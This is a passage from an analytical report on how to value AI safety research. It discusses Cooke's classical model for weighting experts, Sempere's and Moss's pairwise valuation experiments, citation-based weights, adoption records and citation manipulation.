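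$$D = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

*D* is zero for a perfect match. For a well-calibrated expert, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. A score near 1 means the answers fit her stated probabilities, and a score near 0 means they almost certainly do not.

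An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also includes an information score. The analyst sets a range of plausible values and finds the share *r* of it that each of the expert's four intervals covers. The score for one question is

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

and the analyst averages it over the questions. It is higher when the expert concentrates her probability in a small part of the range. When answers span several orders of magnitude, the analyst uses a logarithmic scale.

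An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score, but it is zero if her calibration score falls below a cut-off α. With a suitable cut-off, an expert maximises her expected score in the long run only by stating what she believes. The theory requires a positive cut-off but does not determine its value. Analysts usually try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and keep the one that produces the best-scoring combined answers on the calibration questions. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, noted that some practitioners instead set the cut-off low enough for every expert to receive some weight. He thought this inconsistent with the theory but said it had worked well.

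### Two experts and one question

Suppose an analyst asks two experts what percentage of the papers in an adjacent field help with AI safety. Expert A answers 30, 50 and 70, and expert B answers 5, 15 and 25. Both have also answered ten calibration questions on a scale from 0 to 100, giving ranges as wide as these. The last column shows what would happen if B had done much worse on those ten questions.

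| | Expert A | Expert B | B with poor calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch *D* | 0.89 | 2.98 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.0022 |
| Expert weight in a panel with A | – | 51% | 0.5% |

In the middle column, B's narrower ranges make up for a lower calibration score, so the two experts get about equal weight. In the last column, six of the ten true values fall outside B's ranges, which should have contained nine, and B loses almost all influence even without a cut-off. Calibration largely determines the weights because calibration scores commonly vary by several orders of magnitude, while information scores vary only by a small factor.

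The calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.39 come from an example in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (2021), where Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into the difference. With ten questions, 0.83 is the highest possible score, because a perfect score would require half a true value in an interval. The lower-scoring expert gave the same ranges as the other and differed only in four medians, which exactly matched the true values. The method counts an exact match as falling in the interval below the median, which lowered this expert's score.

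The analyst then averages the two probability distributions using the expert weights. With 49% for A and 51% for B, the combined median is about 25 and the 90% range runs from 6 to 69, which preserves the disagreement. Averaging the three numbers directly would give 17, 32 and 47. That range is much narrower, and A thinks its centre is probably too low while B thinks it is almost certainly too high. In a field with two camps, a narrow range around a compromise would hide the dispute.

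### The validation record

The classical model has an unusually large test record, because every study includes questions with known answers. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examines 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to invasive fish. Panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. The combined answers were scored by multiplying calibration by information. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in all but one study, typically by a factor of 3.4.

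That test favours performance weighting because the same questions set the weights and measured the result. A better test uses some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combination. When Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies, and its typical advantage fell to a factor of 1.4. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of 26 or more wins would be about 0.001. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the data to 49 studies, and performance weighting won in 42 of them.

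The individual experts did much worse than the combinations. In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) reported that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate, meaning they had a calibration score of at least 0.05. In the larger set, 133 of 516 experts were. A funder who picks one respected researcher to set quality weights should therefore expect her to be overconfident or otherwise miscalibrated.

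Eight of the 33 panels assessed the effectiveness of a US health foundation's grants on children's health insurance, tobacco control and childhood obesity. These panels come closest to valuing research. One of them, on insurance enrolment in Nebraska, was the only failure in the first test, but performance weights did better in all eight when the analysts held back a fifth of the questions. The panels were small, with four to seven experts each. Officials can count how many children enrol, which is an advantage that AI safety lacks.

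Critics have questioned both the tests and the size of the benefit. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the omitted question. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40.

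Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The two experts deserve equal weight, and together they predict 50%. If the analyst removes a tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert four to one, and the combination gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the same effect in reverse. Over ten tosses, this makes the combination look about a hundred times less likely to be right than it was.

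A second criticism is that performance weights are less well calibrated than equal weights, and this holds even in the better test, which uses held-back questions. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on those questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Performance weights scored higher overall because their ranges were more informative. An analyst who mainly wants ranges that contain the truth as often as they should could reasonably prefer equal weights. For best guesses, the evidence favours performance weights. In an earlier analysis of 75 million held-back predictions, their median was closer to the truth 74% of the time.

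Bolger and Rowe argued in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to help much, because it is hard to measure expertise well enough to base the weights on it. Cooke objected, in a 2015 paper with the same title, that their evaluation left out extensive public data on experts' performance.

Cooke and colleagues later tested whether differences between experts were just luck. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members a thousand times. If some experts are more skilled than others, shuffling spreads their good answers across the panel. In 20 of 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than those of 95% of the shuffled panels, whereas luck alone would produce only two or three such studies. This is strong evidence that some experts are persistently better than others at judging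 uncertainty, though the studies tested this only for measurable things.

The calibration score also assumes that the questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulates panels of eight experts with 20 related questions and finds that the usual score penalises even well-calibrated experts. The final weights may be less affected, because clearly worse experts still get lower scores. But when the analyst optimises the cut-off, almost all the weight goes to one or two of the eight experts. Questions about AI would often be related, since one strong new model can make forecasts for many benchmarks wrong at once.

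### Fifteen works and six researchers

The classical model has mostly dealt with measurable quantities. Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute tried to elicit the value of research itself. The first of his two experiments, described in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), asked six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, to value 15 works. These ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher spent one to two hours using an app that showed two works at a time, and entered how many times as valuable one was as the other.

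Sempere assigned a value of 1 to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a paper on how measures fail once people optimise for them. To value another work, he took every chain of comparisons that led steadily up or down to this reference, multiplied the ratios along each chain and took the geometric mean of the results. He had hoped the answers would agree well enough to define a common unit of research value.

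The researchers ranked the works fairly similarly but disagreed greatly about how much more valuable one was than another. From the least to the most valuable work, Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude and Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6. The group average was 7.6. Leech had previously proposed a weight of 0.2 for adjacent academic work.

Individuals also gave inconsistent answers. Misha Yagudin valued one work at twice a second, the second at 100 times a third, and the third at twice a fourth. The first should therefore be worth 400 times the fourth, but when he compared them directly, he said 33 times. Leech's direct comparison of two works gave a ratio of 10, while a chain of his comparisons gave 50,000, even though he had been trying to be consistent.

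Part of the trouble was that some participants were unsure what "value" meant. Sempere later wanted to specify whether it was total value or only value that would not have existed otherwise. Linch Zhang, one of the six, said he had little intuition for the latter without thinking deeply about a work, because most of the impact depends on whether a few specific consequences follow. In the discussion below the post, one commenter defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between a wiki stub and the book *Superintelligence*, on the grounds that the book had 100,000 times the readers, 1,000 times the importance and 1,000 times the new ideas, multiplied together. Another pointed to an argument that charities in the same field probably differ by a factor of less than about five.

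### A statistical model for comparisons

Sempere's method counts a chain of three comparisons as heavily as one direct answer, although each link adds its own error. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalysed the data with a model that allows for this. If works *i* and *j* have true values η<sub>i</sub> and η<sub>j</sub> in the rater's mind, her stated ratio is the true ratio times a random error. Taking logarithms turns this into a linear regression:

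$$Y_{ij} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \sigma\varepsilon_{ij}$$

*Y* is the logarithm of the stated ratio, β is the logarithm of a work's value and ε is a random error with standard deviation 1. The analyst sets one β to zero as the reference and estimates the others by least squares. The rater can compare any pairs, as long as a chain of comparisons connects every work to every other.

The remaining parameter, σ, measures how inconsistent the rater is. For five of the six researchers it was between 0.86 and 1.04, so a typical answer was off by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.8 from the rater's own fitted values. The difference between Yagudin's chained estimate of 400 and his direct answer of 33 is unremarkable by this standard. The chain combines three answers, each with its own error, and the direct answer has one error, so the gap between their logarithms has a standard deviation of 2σ, or about 1.7.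 The actual gap was 2.5. If these four answers were the only evidence, least squares would give the direct answer three times the weight of the chain and estimate the ratio at 62, compared with 115 for the geometric mean.

Leech's σ was 2.22, which means a typical error of about a factor of nine. It fell to 0.87 when Moss removed four outlying answers. Moss recommends regression methods that are less sensitive to outliers. He also advises raters not to aim for consistency, because answers they work out from earlier ones are not independent measurements.

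The range of estimates depends on the method used. Moss's estimates for Leech span about 9 orders of magnitude, compared with 12.6 under Sempere's method. Much of that range comes from differences among the least valuable works, which hardly affect a total. In Moss's estimates, Shannon's paper and *Superintelligence* account for about 99% of the value Leech gave to all 15 works combined. An analyst adding up effective effort therefore needs good estimates for the few most valuable contributions, and can tolerate large errors in the rest.

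Moss was impressed by how well the six raters agreed. On his measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, the group scored 0.70 and pairs of raters ranged from 0.40 to 0.91. It is misleading to compare this with the 0.2 or so that is common for single reviewers of grant applications, because Moss's raters faced easy contrasts that raise agreement. Almost anyone, for example, would rank Shannon's paper above a forum comment. The 0.70 is roughly the share of variation that comes from real differences between works. If the works' values had been only a third as spread out on the logarithmic scale, with the same disagreement between raters, it would have fallen to about 0.21.

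To combine the raters' estimates, Moss assumes that each work has one underlying value, which every rater estimates with some error. Under this model, Shannon's paper is worth between 44 and 10,740 times the reference paper, with 95% confidence. A range with the same proportional width around a quality weight of 0.03 would run from about 0.002 to 0.47. In the hypothetical field of 100 specialists and 1,000 adjacent researchers, effective effort could then be anywhere from 102 to 570. Even this range may be too narrow for AI safety, because if two camps hold different theories of what would help, there may be no single value for both to estimate.

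### Nine grants and a discussion

Later in 2022, in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere asked six people to value nine grants, which ranged from about $100,000 to more than $1.1 million. Four of the six had taken part in the first experiment. Looking back after four years, the participants estimated how much difference each grant had made, giving ranges instead of single numbers.

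Participants first made two sets of estimates. They made one using pairwise comparisons in the app. For the other, they sorted the grants into categories, compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, and compared those references with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. Five people completed both. If a person had stable opinions, the two 90% ranges for a grant should have been nearly the same, but in 19 of 45 cases they did not overlap. This happened for six of one person's nine grants and for one of another's.

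The participants then saw both sets side by side and gave a best guess. About a month after the first estimates, the group held a one-hour discussion, and participants divided roughly 100 units of value among the grants. Their ranges now mostly overlapped. Six people gave ranges for a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI. The narrowest was 48 to 90, the widest was 0.1 to 1,000, and another was −16 to 54.

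All six ranges include the values from 48 to 54, but that is weak evidence of agreement, because a range from 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost any opinion. One person also thought the grant might have done harm. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the discussion, because between the two rounds a month passed, the method of answering changed, and Sempere switched from reporting means to medians. One participant also missed the discussion and only read the notes.

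Real convergence could occur because people learned the same relevant facts or because they deferred to a confident speaker. Deference can also improve accuracy if the group defers to whoever knows most about each grant. Sempere considered convergence a weak but positive sign of accuracy.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed data from 40 panels with known answers, covering 698 experts, and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts who agreed more with their colleagues about which ranges held the truth tended to be better calibrated if the panel was accurate on the whole, and worse calibrated if it was not. Agreement is therefore reassuring mainly when there is already a reason to trust the panel, and in AI safety, whether to trust the panel is usually the point in dispute.

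A better test would split the participants into two groups that discuss the same grants separately. With six independent raters in each group, the two averages would typically differ by about 0.6 of one rater's standard deviation before discussion. If discussion spreads relevant facts, the averages should move closer together. If people mostly defer to others in their group, the members of each group will agree more with one another, but the gap between the averages will stay the same or grow. Sempere similarly suggested having a separate group or a person of known good judgement value the grants independently.

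Such a test would take a modest amount of staff time. The exercise took an estimated 20 to 40 hours, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. Sempere calculated that 0.5 to 2 full-time workers could evaluate the 300 to 1,000 grants he guessed effective altruist funders made each year. He recommended the method for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements, but wanted more thorough methods for important decisions.

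### No answer key for research value

The classical model scores experts against known answers, but there are no known answers for the value of safety research, such as how much a 2018 paper reduced the risk of catastrophe.

Calibration questions on nearby subjects are the usual substitute. Hanea and Nane rank predictions within the same subject as best and past facts from an adjacent subject as a last resort. For AI safety, an analyst could ask how many developers will adopt a monitoring technique within a year, or what score a new model will get on a safety test. These questions would identify people who know the field and can judge their own uncertainty. But Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend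 on each other. Estimating how much a technique helps may differ just as much from predicting how many developers will adopt it.

Another substitute is to have people forecast the verdict of a later panel. Sempere originally planned to have forecasters predict how valuable his group would find a new project. The panel's verdict provides a definite answer, so an analyst can score the forecasters and weight them by their records. A panel that meets five years later will also know things the forecasters did not, such as whether anyone built on the work.

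However, the forecasters learn to predict the panel's judgement, which can differ from the research's real worth. If half of what the panel's members agree on is a common prejudice, a perfect forecast of their shared view will have a correlation of only 0.71 with real worth. If the panel has five members with a single-rater reliability of 0.2, that forecast's correlation with the panel's actual verdict will be at most 0.75, because the rest of the verdict is noise. Forecasters also do better by predicting the prejudice than by ignoring it, so rewarding accurate forecasts would reward people who share it. Choosing the later panel from several camps, and scoring the forecast for each camp separately, would at least make the disagreement visible.

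An analyst can check whether an expert's estimates are consistent without knowing the true values, by measuring σ, repeating questions after a month or comparing two methods, as Sempere did. These checks can catch bad estimates, because people who contradict themselves by a factor of 1,000 cannot be reliable guides to ratios. But a person can be consistently wrong, so the checks cannot confirm that an estimate is good.

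It also helps to break the value into steps, because some of the estimates can eventually be compared with what happened. For the Oxford grant, Sempere assumed a 12% chance that someone builds human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it happens in Britain and a 90% chance that Google DeepMind does it. He then assumed that the grant's recipients raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. The first three questions will eventually have known answers, and an analyst can score forecasters on similar questions now. The 5-point improvement can't be checked this way, and Sempere could imagine a better estimate anywhere from below 0.5 to above 5 points.

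Writing out the steps also exposes mistakes. Sempere reported that these numbers imply a reduction in existential risk of about 0.081%, but they multiply to 0.16%. When he replaced them with ranges, he got 0.52%. The sixfold gap between his estimates of 0.081% and 0.52% gives some idea of how much precision to expect.

Two newer studies of the classical model can improve how expert judgements are handled once calibration questions exist, but neither offers a way to create those questions for research value. Cooke's 2025 analysis uses forecasts of quantities with known values, and the 2026 study of related questions uses simulated answers.

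### Panels, briefings and reference items

An organiser can influence the result before anyone answers, most powerfully by choosing who takes part. In the invented field, a panel split evenly between weights of 0.02 and 0.2 puts effective effort at 210. The estimate falls to 150 if five of six members favour the low weight, and rises to 270 if five favour the high weight. In either case, the organiser could truthfully say that the panel included both views.

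The result also depends on the rule for combining answers. The geometric mean of the balanced panel's weights is 0.063, which gives an effective effort of 163 instead of 210. An organiser who sees the answers first can pick the rule that gives the result she prefers, so she should publish the rule and the criteria for choosing experts beforehand.

Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted. He had no evident stake in the result, but people in the same circles may share opinions, and in a small field they may also be judging their own or their friends' work. In the first experiment, Zhang valued one of his own two posts more highly than the others did, but his valuation of the second was towards the lower end of the group's, so there is no clear sign of favouritism.

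Briefings can anchor a whole panel. Sempere gave participants summaries of the nine grants to save them time. Some complained that the summaries contained his opinions, while others found those opinions useful. He later thought he should have supplied facts and sources first and shown any opinions only after participants had made their own estimates. Keeping participants' pre-discussion estimates also helps, because readers can see how far a briefing or a persuasive colleague later moved them.

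The choice of reference item can reverse a conclusion when raters' estimates are combined with an arithmetic mean, even though it only sets the unit. Suppose one rater thinks project X is worth ten times as much as project Y and another thinks it is worth a tenth as much. If Y is the reference, the two values of X are 10 and 0.1, and their arithmetic mean makes X about five times as valuable as Y. If X is the reference, the same two opinions make Y about five times as valuable as X. The geometric mean makes them equal in both cases.

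Sempere and Moss avoided this problem by using geometric means or logarithms, but neither method works when a value can be negative. In the grants experiment, some estimates ranged from harm to benefit, which Sempere found "wrought havoc" on his combined distributions. In a field where people disagree about whether some research does harm, an analyst may have to average the values directly and check whether the ranking changes with the reference item.

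Individual experts can also slant their answers. The classical model gives them a reason to be honest on calibration questions, but not on a target question whose answer will never be known. An expert could earn a high weight on the calibration questions and then exaggerate the value of her own research agenda on the target question. Hanea and Nane note that analysts can mix the two kinds of question, and that experts may not recognise calibration questions about future events. That protection is weak for research value, because experts would be able to tell a question about how much a line of work is worth from questions with answers that can be checked.

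## Citations and adoption

Citations seem to let analysts avoid relying on expert judgements that can't be checked, because thousands of researchers produce them as a by-product of their own work. Each reference in a paper is a small sign that its author found an earlier work worth mentioning, and databases such as Google Scholar count these references for free. Adoption, the use of a method or tool in practice, is recorded less consistently.

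### From citations to a weight

The simplest rule gives every author of a paper all of its citations. It favours old papers, which have had longer to collect them, and fields where people write long reference lists. Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, review the usual corrections. The most common one divides a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year, so a score of 2 means twice the average. Another gives each of *n* co-authors 1/*n* of the credit. If paper *i* has *c* citations, *n* authors and a field-and-year average of *e*, a researcher who worked for *T* years scores

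$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{n_i\,e_i}$$

A researcher's quality weight is her score divided by the reference worker's score. Giovanni Abramo and Ciriaco Andrea D'Angelo use a similar score for Italian academics but divide by salary instead of years, which gives a weight per euro spent. Most other countries lack the data to use their method.

Percentile rules score a paper by its citation rank among its peers, rather than by its number of citations. CWTS Leiden Ranking's *Indicators* (2025), the guide to a ranking of universities, lists as an indicator the number of a university's papers that are among the 10% most cited in their field and year. A finer scheme gives one point to papers in the bottom half, two to those in the next quarter, and so on.

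The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. The table shows three hypothetical papers from fields with top-10% cut-offs of 150, 40 and 12 citations.

| Paper | Citations | Field average | Authors | Citations ÷ average | Same, per author | In top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 60 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.33 | No |
| B | 45 | 15 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| C | 20 | 4 | 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | Yes |

Paper A ranks first by raw citations, but dividing by the field average moves it to last place and puts C first. If the analyst also splits the credit, B ranks first. B and C tie under the percentile rule.

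Percentile classes prevent one famous paper from outweighing all the others, but a quality weight may need to reflect differences that large. In one set of valuations that Moss reanalysed, two of 15 works held about 99% of the value. A scheme that gives the best class a few points and the worst class one point cannot represent such a gap.

Splitting the credit also has a technical justification. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, argue that giving every co-author full credit makes proper normalisation impossible. Suppose a field has two papers, a single-author paper that scores 0.5 and a three-author paper that scores 1.5. The average paper scores 1. With full credit, the average across the four authors is (0.5 + 3 × 1.5)/4, or 1.25, so the field appears to perform above its own average. If the three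 co-authors each get a third of the credit for their paper, the average is (0.5 + 1.5)/2, or 1.

All these corrections depend on what counts as a field. An interpretability paper, which studies what happens inside an AI model, might have 60 citations. If the average is 20 in machine learning, 30 in AI safety and 60 in interpretability, its score is 3, 2 or 1, depending on the field used. Waltman and van Eck point out that an analyst can keep narrowing the comparison until every difference between papers counts as noise. They regard the choice of how narrowly to define a field as a value judgement with no objective answer.

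Normalising has a more serious drawback for quality weights, because it makes the average paper in every field score 1 and so erases any difference in relevance between fields. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that the average AI safety article has 28 citations and the average AI article has 16. Raw counts would therefore give safety articles a weight of 1.75 relative to AI articles in general, while comparing each group with its own average would give both a weight of 1. Neither figure measures how much the work helps to prevent a catastrophe. At best, a normalised score can inform the skill term, *s*, for people on the same line of work, and the analyst still has to get the relevance term, *r*, from another source.

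### What a citation can show

A citation shows that someone knew of a work and chose to mention it. When Riedel and Deibel collected citation counts for the field in 2020, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, they warned that citations measure at best how much people discuss a paper, and compared this with Twitter, where the most discussed topics are not the most important. Discussion is still some evidence of usefulness, since work that nobody has heard of can rarely help anyone, but the two can differ for several reasons.

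The first citations to a paper usually arrive after other researchers have read it, done their own work and published. A researcher in her second year may therefore have almost none, however good she is. Dividing a paper's citations by the average for its year corrects for this only if the dates are right. Riedel and Deibel dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date when a journal published it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, had circulated since at least 2017 but counted as a 2020 paper under this rule. Comparing it with other 2020 papers would favor it, because it had three more years to collect citations.

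Field size limits how many citations are possible. If a research agenda produces 30 papers a year, its founder can collect at most 60 citations from it in two years, even if every paper cites her main result. In a subfield that produces 3,000 papers a year, she would reach the same total if only 1% of them cited her. An analyst who uses raw counts will therefore give low weights to people on neglected agendas, which a donor may be looking for.

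Standard citation counts also do not distinguish support from criticism. If a rival camp writes 40 papers explaining why a safety plan would fail, the plan gains 40 citations. An analyst can separate support from criticism only by reading the sentences around each reference.

Finally, researchers may cite safety work because it makes AI systems more capable. In 2022 OpenAI published a method for training language models to follow instructions using people's ratings of their answers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) reported 13,000 citations for it in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Some people who cited it wanted models that respect their users' intentions, and others wanted a better product. The citation count does not distinguish between these motives, and knowing them would not show how the work affected risk.

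### Work that the databases miss

AI safety researchers publish in many places that citation databases cover poorly. Riedel and Deibel's collection included 358 web items, of which 161 came from three discussion forums: the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. These posts had no citation counts on Google Scholar. Riedel and Deibel thought that comments and upvotes could help identify the notable ones, but votes also have problems.

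Some organisations barely appear because they do not publish. By 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, kept its research private by default. The database's only formal papers from the institute for that year had first been released several years earlier. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supported other people's research without requiring them to acknowledge it, so the papers linked to it were only part of its work. A citation-based weight would be close to zero for the first group and too low for the second, regardless of the quality of their work.

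Missing formats can even reverse a trend. Riedel and Deibel counted technical safety research in 2019 and 2020 in several ways.

| What they counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Blog posts included | 125 | 161 | +29% |

They cautioned that a typical blog post contains less research than a typical paper and that they had gathered the posts haphazardly. They never found a convincing explanation for the drop in formal papers.

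Citation databases can also miss research by companies. Strauss and colleagues studied five AI companies and six American universities, starting from OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work. OpenAlex contained most preprints but left out papers that companies published only on their own websites. It had no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues added them by hand. After splitting credit among co-authors, they counted 62 Anthropic papers on generative AI with 8,127 citations, or 131 per paper, compared with 22 per paper for the universities. An analyst who relied on OpenAlex alone would have given Anthropic, one of the most cited groups in the field, a weight of zero.

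Even the corrected data omitted OpenAI's paper with 13,000 citations. Its authors all worked at OpenAI, so including it would have raised the company's total from 17,709 citations to about 30,700, or 73%. One missing record can distort a weight this much because citations are so unevenly distributed.

The ratio of 22 to 131 is 0.17, close to the weight of 0.2 that Leech assumed for academic work adjacent to AI safety. The match is a coincidence and does not test his assumption, because the citation figures cover all generative AI research and count papers rather than years of work.

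Companies can also stop publishing. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and noted a press report that the company might be holding research back for competitive reasons. If its researchers kept working as hard on unpublished projects, their citation-based weights would fall even though they achieved as much as before.

Stricter databases leave out more research. The Leiden Ranking calculates normalised scores only for work in journals and book series that meet its criteria, which excludes preprints and ordinary conference proceedings. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, so in this field the most careful normalisation covers the least representative part of the research.

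### Where the boundary falls

Before adding up citations, an analyst has to decide which papers are about AI safety. Riedel and Deibel required that concern about the safety of transformative AI (systems powerful enough to change society profoundly) directly motivated the work. They excluded papers that someone would probably have written without that concern. They did not include papers just for being relevant to AI safety, because too many would have qualified, including much of the research on adversarial robustness.

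ETO defines AI safety as research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. That includes work on bias, fairness and explaining a model's outputs. ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles and used the labels to help build a classifier, which sorted the rest. ETO describes its definition as deliberately broad and its totals as estimates.

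| Source | Boundary | Period | Items | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | Formal research by safety organisations, motivated by transformative AI | 2016–2020 | about 360 | 72 |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability of generative AI, from 11 institutions | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 224 |
| ETO | Broad definition, English-language articles worldwide | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 7,500 |

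ETO's yearly figure is about a hundred times Riedel and Deibel's. Growth explains part of the gap, since ETO's count rose 312% between 2018 and 2023. But that rate still implies more than 2,000 articles in 2018, and most of the difference comes from how each group defined safety research. An analyst who used ETO's total to measure effort on preventing catastrophe would be giving papers on fairness in lending decisions a weight of 1.

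ETO's definition is broader overall, but it excludes some work that Riedel and Deibel counted. ETO usually leaves out research agendas and papers on public policy, while Riedel and Deibel included governance and strategy as "meta safety". A governance researcher could therefore have a respectable record in Riedel and Deibel's smaller database and none in ETO's.

More recent studies define the field differently. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines 69,290 papers published in ten major venues between 2020 and 2025, only 2.5% of them from venues on ethics and society. It covers peer-reviewed conference research thoroughly but leaves out forum posts and companies' own reports. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps the field by co-authorship because citations are a noisy, imperfect measure of how people received an idea.

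The boundary affects who ranks highest as well as the total. Riedel and Deibel found that borderline papers, such as those on self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can dominate a list of the most cited work. In its latest data, for 2019 to 2024, ETO counts 14% of articles with an American author as highly cited, and these have about 68% of the citations. If several of them are borderline, including or excluding them could affect the result more than hundreds of ordinary papers.

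### Adoption

Some research helps only if someone uses it, so assessing it calls for a record of use. Four kinds of record are available, each controlled by different people. One is the system card, a document in which a developer describes the tests and safeguards for a new AI model.

| Record | What it measures | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Software downloads | How often people or machines fetch a tool | The website that hosts the tool |
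| Benchmark reuse | How often others test models on it | Researchers and developers, who choose which scores to report |
| Methods named in system cards | Whether a developer says it used a method on a released model | The developer |
| Standards and law | Whether an official body requires or recommends a practice | The committee or legislature that writes the text |

Downloads are the easiest measure of adoption to count and to inflate. Automated systems often fetch the same package every time a programmer tests a change, so one busy team can look like a thousand users, and an author can write a script that repeatedly downloads her own tool. Benchmark reuse is harder to fake because other people have to publish results, but a benchmark can become popular because it is cheap to run or because new models do well on it.

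A method described in a system card has been used in a product, which is much closer to affecting risk than a citation is. But the developer decides what to disclose. It can use an outside researcher's idea without naming her, or describe at length a safeguard that does little. Citation databases don't supply the missing information, and Strauss and colleagues deliberately left system cards out of their dataset.

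Laws and standards are public and hard for one researcher to influence, but they rarely name the sources of their ideas. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but the provision cites no paper. An analyst would have to trace the idea through drafts, consultations and advisers, and much of the credit might belong to people who wrote briefings rather than research.

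The best-documented case of adoption in AI safety is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that an AI system could learn a task from people's choices between pairs of short video clips, without anyone writing down the goal. OpenAI's 2022 paper used the approach to train models to follow written instructions. The company made those models the default for its paying developers and used the approach for ChatGPT later that year. Other leading developers also adopted it.

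How much weight to give this work is still disputed. Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping to bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence. Someone who thinks the method taught models to respect what people want would give it a large positive weight, while someone who thinks it mainly sped up AI development would give it a negative one, though both would agree on every fact about adoption. The record also does not settle how to divide the credit among the 2017 team, the 2022 team and earlier researchers who studied learning from preferences.

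Adoption is also delayed, and the delay varies with the type of work. An engineer's testing tool can spread within weeks, while a theoretical result may take ten years to influence a system. Setting weights by adoption alone would give most of a field's theorists a weight of zero.

### Bought, traded and invented citations

People can buy citations or fabricate them. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, invented a researcher at an invented university, used ChatGPT to write 20 papers under that name, and uploaded them to preprint servers. Google Scholar credited the fictional author with 380 citations, the total that 20 papers would produce if each cited the other 19. The author became the 36th most cited person in the research area "Fake News".

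The team then contacted a company that offered 50 citations for $300 or 100 for $500, and bought 50. The citations arrived within 40 days in five papers, four of them in the same journal. When one preprint server deleted the invented author's papers, the citations from them stayed on Google Scholar. Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed academics at leading universities. Most respondents considered citations when judging candidates, and over 60% of those used Google Scholar as their main source. Only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, so the percentages are rough.

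Other sellers work through ResearchGate, a social network where academics share papers. For *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) collected 2,988 papers from five suspicious accounts and found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. These groups supplied 22 of one author's 27 citations (81%) and 224 of another's 436. They note that appearing in a group does not prove that someone paid, because sellers may add other authors to hide the real customers.

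Researchers can also raise their citation counts without buying citations, by citing themselves. *Self-citation pattern among world's top 2 % of the scientists* puts the generally accepted level of self-citation at 10% to 20% of citations, and higher in specialised fields with few researchers, where there are fewer other people to cite. If 20 people write equally often and cite everyone evenly, each gives 5% of their references to their own work, compared with 0.05% among 2,000 people. Analysts can remove self-citations fairly easily. In *A standardized citation metrics author database annotated for scientific field*, Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues (2019) built a database of 100,000 leading scientists that gives every measure with and without self-citations.

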